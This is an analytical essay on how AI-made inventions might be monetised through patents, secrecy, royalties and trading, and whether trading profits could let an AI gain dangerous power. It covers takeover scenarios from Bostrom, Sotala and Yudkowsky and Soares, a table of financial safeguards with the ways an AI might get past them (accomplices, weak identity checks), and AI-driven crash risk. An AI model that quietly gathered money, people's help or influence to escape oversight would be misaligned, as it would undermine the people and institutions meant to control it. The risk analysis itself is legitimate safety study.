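In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, which excluded many software inventions from patent protection. The case was about a method of reducing risk in financial trades, so a company whose AI discovered a better trading rule probably could not patent it. Mathematical theorems are not patentable either, so OpenAI could not have charged royalties for using the results in its 722 manuscripts.

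Challenging up to 20 claims of a granted patent at the USPTO costs $51,875 in official fees, plus much more for lawyers. A competitor would pay this to challenge a patent that threatened a large product, though not to challenge 100,000 patents. Its own AI could help find prior art. The USPTO has accepted fewer of these challenges since 2025, which favours patent owners.

The closest precedent for a mass invention programme is Intellectual Ventures, which the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold co-founded in 2000. It brought scientists together to think of inventions and at one time filed about 500 patent applications a year, though it bought most of its tens of thousands of patents. It raised more than $5 billion from investors and reported roughly $3 billion in licence fees over its first decade and a half, which is not an extraordinary return.

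Acacia Research, long the best-known listed company in this business, had revenue of about $250 million in its best year, 2012. It has since moved into buying ordinary companies. James Bessen and Michael Meurer estimated that disputes with firms that assert patents without making products cost American companies about $29 billion in 2011. Critics considered this too high. Even if it was right, an AI's owner who took over the entire business would make less than $29 billion a year, because the estimate includes the defendants' legal fees.

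### Secrets and royalties

A company can avoid the patent office by keeping an invention secret. Secrecy requires no fees or human inventor and has no time limit. In a 1994 survey of almost 1,500 American industrial laboratories, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh found that companies generally considered secrecy and being first to market more effective than patents for protecting new products.

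Secrecy works best for manufacturing methods that customers never see. If an AI found a cheaper way to make an ordinary plastic, competitors could study the plastic without learning the method. Secrecy would not protect a new battery coating for long, because rivals could buy the battery and analyse it. Rivals are also allowed to use whatever they discover independently, and good AI would help them discover it.

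The owner of a secret has to make and sell products to profit from it. An AI company could instead leave that to its customers and collect royalties on their discoveries. Under the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, customers have generally owned whatever the models produce for them and owed no royalty. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that licensing and agreements based on intellectual property could become sources of income as AI spread into fields such as drug discovery.

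Some companies already have such agreements with individual partners. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, agreed to look for medicines for Eli Lilly and Novartis in return for $82.5 million upfront, up to about $2.9 billion more if its work reached certain goals, and royalties on sales. Less than 3% of the total before royalties was guaranteed. The rest depends on years of laboratory work and clinical trials, and most medicines that enter trials fail.

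A general royalty would be harder to introduce. Suppose a chemist uses a model that costs $200 a month to discover a coating worth $100 million, and the developer demands 5%. The chemist would save $5 million by using a slightly worse model without a royalty. Developers could charge royalties widely only if their model were much better than the alternatives and they could prove that it had contributed to each discovery.

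### Trading on the invention

An inventor can also profit by trading on the price changes that the invention will cause. Hirshleifer (1971) illustrated this with Eli Whitney, who received a US patent in 1794 for the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. Whitney and his partners spent years trying to stop others from copying it, with little success.

Hirshleifer distinguished two effects of an invention. The technological effect is the gain from producing things better or more cheaply. The pecuniary effect is the movement of wealth between people when prices change.

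Suppose the gin cuts the cost of a pound of cotton from 30 cents to 20 cents, and that yearly sales would rise from 1 million to 5 million pounds if the price fell by the same amount. Buyers would save 10 cents on each of the first million pounds, or $100,000. They would gain an average of 5 cents on each of the other 4 million, or $200,000. The technological benefit is $300,000 a year.

A patent owner who could charge every buyer a different fee might collect the invention's full value to them. If demand falls in a straight line as the fee rises, the most profitable single fee is 6.25 cents a pound, which brings in about $156,000 a year but halves cotton production to 2.5 million pounds. Whitney collected far less than he hoped because so many people copied his cotton gin.

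But Whitney also knew before anyone else that land suitable for cotton would become more valuable. Suppose he could buy it for $2 an acre and sell it for $5 once the gin had spread. He would make $3 an acre without suing anyone. He would even want people to copy the gin, since more cotton growing would raise the price of his land. Hirshleifer listed other prices the gin would affect, including those of cotton, warehouses, good sites along transport routes and enslaved people. Some people probably made money from these changes, though Whitney apparently did not.

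Hirshleifer also explained why this route might fail. With $1,000, Whitney could have bought 500 acres and made $1,500, while someone with $1 million could have made $1.5 million from the same knowledge. He could have tried to sell the secret to a richer investor, but that would have been difficult. Other events could also have moved prices the wrong way. For example, a war or a bad harvest might have pushed the price of cotton up even if the gin pushed it down.

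The profit also has no fixed relation to the invention's value. A small improvement in locomotives might lead a railway company to choose a different route, which would greatly change land prices along both routes while hardly improving transport. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that profits from speculation might reward inventors more than enough or far too little.

The owner of a leading AI would be in a better position than Whitney. It could have billions of dollars to invest and could trade shares and derivatives instead of buying land acre by acre. It could also reduce its exposure to unrelated risks, for example by betting against lithium miners while buying shares in other mining companies. As the inventor, it could choose when to announce the news, which Aschenbrenner couldn't do when he bet on the AI boom. Its own orders would still move prices, and insider-trading law would restrict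 some of its trades.

The fall in gene-editing shares on the day Anthropic announced its enzyme system is a small example. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRSP, NTLA, BEAM, PRME, EDIT Shares Slip*, Intellia fell 3%, CRISPR Therapeutics and Beam each fell about 6%, Editas 8% and Prime Medicine about 12%. Shorting $10 million of each stock beforehand would have made about $3.5 million before costs, though nobody yet knew whether the system could edit genes. But the announcement may not have caused all of these falls. Prime Medicine had risen more than 10% the day before, and Editas had opened 7% higher that morning.

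## Could such profits give an AI or its owner dangerous power?

Trading profits could probably pay for a small AI operation that nobody supervises, and the best trading firms already earn enough to found a rival AI developer. But those profits are far smaller than what the AI industry as a whole spends, and anyone trying to use them to control other people would also have to get past banks, regulators and competitors. AI trading could still do serious harm without anyone seeking power, for instance by making a market crash worse.

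### The argument from money to control

Writers on AI risk often define power as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different goals, so money counts as power. Their argument about where money could lead has four steps:

1. An AI, or a small group that controls one, makes money without attracting much attention.
2. It spends the money on computing power, to run more copies of the AI or to build a better one.
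3. It pays people to do what software can't, and buys influence over companies and officials.
4. It gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it.

Bostrom called the last step a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority for "complete world domination". In *Superintelligence* he imagined an AI that prepares in secret, perhaps gathering income among other things, and acts openly only when resistance would be useless. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* makes a more direct link to trading. It suggests that an AI able to predict the stock market could build up vast wealth, but lists this alongside hacking, manipulating people and replacing service workers.

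An AI might not need such complete superiority to be dangerous. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to threaten a global catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. If several AIs were competing, one might act early despite poor odds, because waiting could let a rival act first. Such an AI might need much less money than one planning to rule the world. However, Sotala emphasises social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, which depend more on skill than on wealth.

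Sotala also doubts that the AI would have to escape or hide. Its owners might put it in charge of a large company to keep up with competitors. Or it might officially only give advice, but have been right so often that nobody dares to overrule it. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a slower version, in which companies replace workers with AI to save money until large parts of society depend on it. This could easily happen at an investment firm. If an AI had outperformed its human managers for ten years, they might stop questioning its orders, and it would then direct billions of dollars that it didn't own.

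In Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI gets money through crime and ordinary freelance work, then uses it to obtain computers and human helpers, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Neither this AI nor the one in the story that opens Tegmark's *Life 3.0* gets rich by trading. Yudkowsky and Soares call the details illustrative, and they explain in the online supplement *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario.

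*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on parables and fiction instead of evidence. That seems fair for the steps involving money, because even a story whose steps fit together can't show how much power a given sum would buy.

The easiest step to believe is that an AI with money could get human help. Another supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, points out that an AI could pay people or just ask them, and that with internet access it could do anything a remote worker can. The Information reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has already given $50,000 in bitcoin to help fund Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted jokes online. Someone then created a joke cryptocurrency in the bot's honour, the bot promoted it unprompted, and the price soared within ten days. But this money came from a gift and a speculative craze rather than good forecasts,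 and the bot's human creator was looking after the money.

### Would a lead grow or leak away?

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a small team could outgrow everyone else. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

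Hanson compared UberTool with the real team of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, years before most people had heard of them. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

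He also listed conditions that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. It tends to grow if each win provides resources for the next one, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they buy from one another. A trader can reinvest profits in the next trade, but only up to the strategy's capacity. Every order also leaks information through the price, so trading is a poor way to build the kind of lead UberTool wanted.

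Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. Engelbart's mouse did not make his team much better at inventing, whereas an AI that designs a better AI could use the improvement immediately. This reply is strong for AI research but weaker for trading, because money improves an AI only after somebody has bought chips, found electricity and trained a new model.

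Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that an AI would have to build its own civilisation. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they note that a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as are available, and they estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. An AI could also use existing factories and laboratories. This answers Hanson's point about the size of the team, but other people would have copies of capable AIs too.

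Managing so many copies might be difficult. In the online story *Potential bottlenecks to taking over the world*, an AI called Pinky explains why it hasn't taken over. In Pinky's account, copies that learn different things end up with different models of the world, so to work together reliably they would have to stop learning or constantly exchange huge amounts of data. If the AI hired people instead, its middle managers would find ways to collect their bonuses without doing what it wanted. One reader asked why an AI that might replace the whole software industry couldn't solve such a problem. Neither side had much evidence, but human companies get harder to run as they grow.

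Others have argued that an AI slightly more intelligent than people could not take over the world alone, just as one human could not take over a band of chimpanzees. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that discussions of AI takeover often neglect such practical obstacles.

Money has often failed to buy success. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (copy hosted on Gwern) gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who had $4.7 billion when he started the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000. SpaceX started two years later with much less money and is now far ahead. Bezos could hire engineers, but he couldn't buy SpaceX's outstanding people and intense culture. The essay argues that AI will weaken this limit on what money can buy, because anyone with enough money could buy as much skilled work as they liked.

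If so, a billion dollars of trading profit would achieve much more than it does now. But so would everyone else's money, so a trader's power over others would depend mainly on its share of the total. A billion dollars is only about 0.001% of what the world produces in a year.

### How the sums compare

Trading firms' earnings are large compared with the cost of running an AI, but small compared with what the industry spends on building it. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Alphabet and Amazon have since raised their plans.

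The cost of a frontier data centre is less certain. The largest one in operation in Epoch AI's September ranking was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. In 2025, analysts at Bernstein estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data centre costs about $35 billion, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said $50–60 billion.

| What the money is | Amount |
|---|---|
| XTX's main British companies, profit in 2025 | $2.3 billion |
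| Medallion, a typical year at $10 billion and 66% before fees | $6.6 billion |
| Jane Street, trading revenue in 2026 | More than $40 billion |
| Anthropic, yearly rate of revenue in July 2026 | More than $65 billion |
| OpenAI, yearly rate of revenue in September 2026 | About $70 billion |
| One 1,000-megawatt data centre, including chips | $35–60 billion |
| Four technology companies, planned investment in 2026 | About $725 billion |

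XTX would need 15 to 26 years of profit to buy one such data centre. Jane Street could perhaps pay for one with a year's trading revenue, if it had no staff or other costs. That revenue is only about 6% of what the four technology companies planned to invest.

Trading has already funded one serious AI developer. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which uses machine learning to pick shares, bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips and created DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. Good engineering evidently helped DeepSeek do a lot with High-Flyer's money. But DeepSeek didn't gain a large lead over its American rivals, and it was never a secret project, since High-Flyer had clients, offices and a well-known founder.

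A small autonomous operation would cost much less. If each leading AI chip rented for $3 an hour, a thousand chips would cost about $26 million a year. A strategy that earned $5 million a year, the approximate limit for Alpha-R1, could pay for about 190 chips. That would be enough to run many copies of an existing model, but not to train a new frontier model.

It would be hard to earn enough to compete with the leading developers without being noticed. The forecaster who made $23 billion a year by being right about American shares 75% of the time would buy nearly $28 billion of shares every day and sell as much the next day. It could afford a large data centre roughly every two years. It would then have to wait for chips and a power supply, which other companies also want, and its suppliers would know about the project.

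### Selling AI or trading with it

In 2019 Altman told an audience that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money, and that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn a return for investors. The columnist Matt Levine joked in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (2025) that this was the generic business model of AI. He suggested that a superintelligence might recommend internet advertising, buying up pest-control firms or stealing everyone's cryptocurrency.

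OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money by selling access to their models, and each now takes in more than Jane Street does from trading. Selling access has a big advantage over trading, because one customer's use of a model doesn't make it less useful to most others, whereas a pricing error disappears once somebody has traded on it.

The market for useful work is also much larger than the pool of money that traders can win from one another. Workers around the world earn very roughly $60 trillion a year. If AI developers collected fees equal to 1% of that, they would take in $600 billion a year, more than the $400 billion that investors in American shares might spend each year trying to beat the market.

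However, XTX and the other leading trading firms keep a large part of their revenue as profit, while OpenAI spent more than it took in through 2025, mostly because computing is so expensive. A developer might therefore keep more of an extra $10 billion from trading than of an extra $10 billion from subscriptions.

A developer could try trading with each new model before releasing it. This would make the most sense for a developer with a very large lead. But such a developer could also charge customers very high prices, and a company that most businesses depend on probably has more power than a hedge fund with the same income.

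### What stands between profit and power

No general rule limits how rich a trader may become. The existing safeguards mostly reveal who is trading, limit borrowing and punish manipulation. They affect a company that owns an AI differently from an AI that no person controls:

| Safeguard | A company that owns an AI | An AI acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity checks:** banks and brokers must establish who their customers are | It passes easily, but authorities then know whom to pursue | A serious barrier, because it has no legal identity and needs a person or company to hold the account |
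| **Broker and lender limits:** brokers cap orders, and US investors can normally borrow at most half the price of shares they buy | They apply, though big trading firms get much higher limits | They apply, and a new account with no history gets little credit |
| **Disclosure:** investors must report a holding of more than 5% of a US listed company | Competitors and journalists can read the reports | The duty falls on whoever holds the account |
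| **Trade surveillance:** exchanges and regulators search orders for signs of manipulation | Managers risk fines, bans and prison | Investigators can find the account, but the AI can't go to prison |
| **Cancelled trades:** exchanges can undo trades at clearly mistaken prices | It loses the gain | It loses the gain |
| **Frozen assets:** courts and some regulators can block an account | It can hire lawyers and appeal | It probably loses the money, because it has no legal right to claim it |

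The threat of punishment is often enough to deter a company, because it has a lot to lose. An AI acting alone might not respond to punishment, so the safeguards work against it mainly by denying it an account or taking its money. They also deter people who might help it, since a person who lends it their name can go to prison.

Some of these safeguards would take effect well before an AI became very rich. US rules require anyone who trades $20 million of shares in a day to register with the SEC as a large trader. Investment managers with at least $100 million in listed US shares must publish their holdings every quarter. Brokers have had to check orders against preset limits since 2011, and Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 to settle charges that its controls were inadequate.

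Authorities can also act before a case is over. India's regulator barred Jane Street from the country's markets until the disputed money was in escrow, where neither side could spend it. Cancelling trades is a narrower remedy. After Knight's 45 minutes of unwanted buying and selling, exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks.

Identity checks are far from perfect. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime has estimated that criminals launder money equal to 2–5% of global GDP each year. An AI might therefore get an account despite the checks, though it would probably need human accomplices.

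They also do little to stop a company from turning lawful profits into influence. Companies and other groups spent about $4.4 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2024, according to the research group OpenSecrets. XTX's profit would have covered half of that, but only a small part of the cost of a frontier data centre. Influence may therefore be the most worrying thing trading profits could buy. Still, spending doesn't guarantee results. Michael Bloomberg spent more than $1 billion of his own money on his 2020 presidential campaign and won only one primary contest, in American Samoa.

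### Crashes and concentration without a plan

AI could also do damage without gaining power over anyone. IMD, a Swiss business school, notes that AI can destabilise the financial system even when it is only doing what it is supposed to do. Much simpler programs did this on May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The report by the SEC and the CFTC describes how the flash crash developed:

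1. In an already nervous market, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
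3. This activity raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.
4. Many traders' systems stopped trading because prices were moving so quickly. With hardly any buyers left, some shares traded for as little as a cent.
5. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and futures prices began to recover.

Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level. The cause of the crash is still disputed. American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders. Whether or not his orders contributed, automated trading could make the crash worse without anyone intending one.

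AI could cause similar trouble if many funds used the same model and sold at the same time. Suppose ten funds each decide to sell 1% of the daily volume of a share that typically moves 2% a day. By the square-root law, each would expect to lower the price by 0.2%, but together they would lower it by about 0.63%. If the fall made their models recommend further sales, or made market makers withdraw, the damage could be much greater.

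In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said AI could make markets more efficient in normal times but more volatile under stress. It found that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed ones typically took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the turmoil of March 2020. The IMF recommended that exchanges review the rules that pause trading after a sharp fall.

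The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report of April 2025 also warned that firms using similar models or data might take similar positions and sell together. It added that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely. A model could do this without seeking power if its training rewarded profit.

There is also evidence against the herding theory. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve gave language models a trading task previously given to people. They report that the models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than people did, though they could be led to follow the herd when told to maximise profit. Models also made very different bets in the public trading contests. Whether AI makes selling more uniform may depend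 mostly on whether funds use different models, data and instructions.

Many financial firms already use the same few AI suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms got 44% of their outside AI models from the three most common providers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from large economies, warned about this dependence in November 2024. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring it. A faulty update to one popular model could affect hundreds of firms at once, before regulators knew which ones used it.

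Trading profits may also become more concentrated. If AI let five firms collect the $100 billion a year that hedge funds might now earn in alpha, each would get $20 billion. A handful of owners would then have much more money to spend on computing, lobbying and buying other companies, even if the firms broke no rules and ordinary investors lost no more than they do today.
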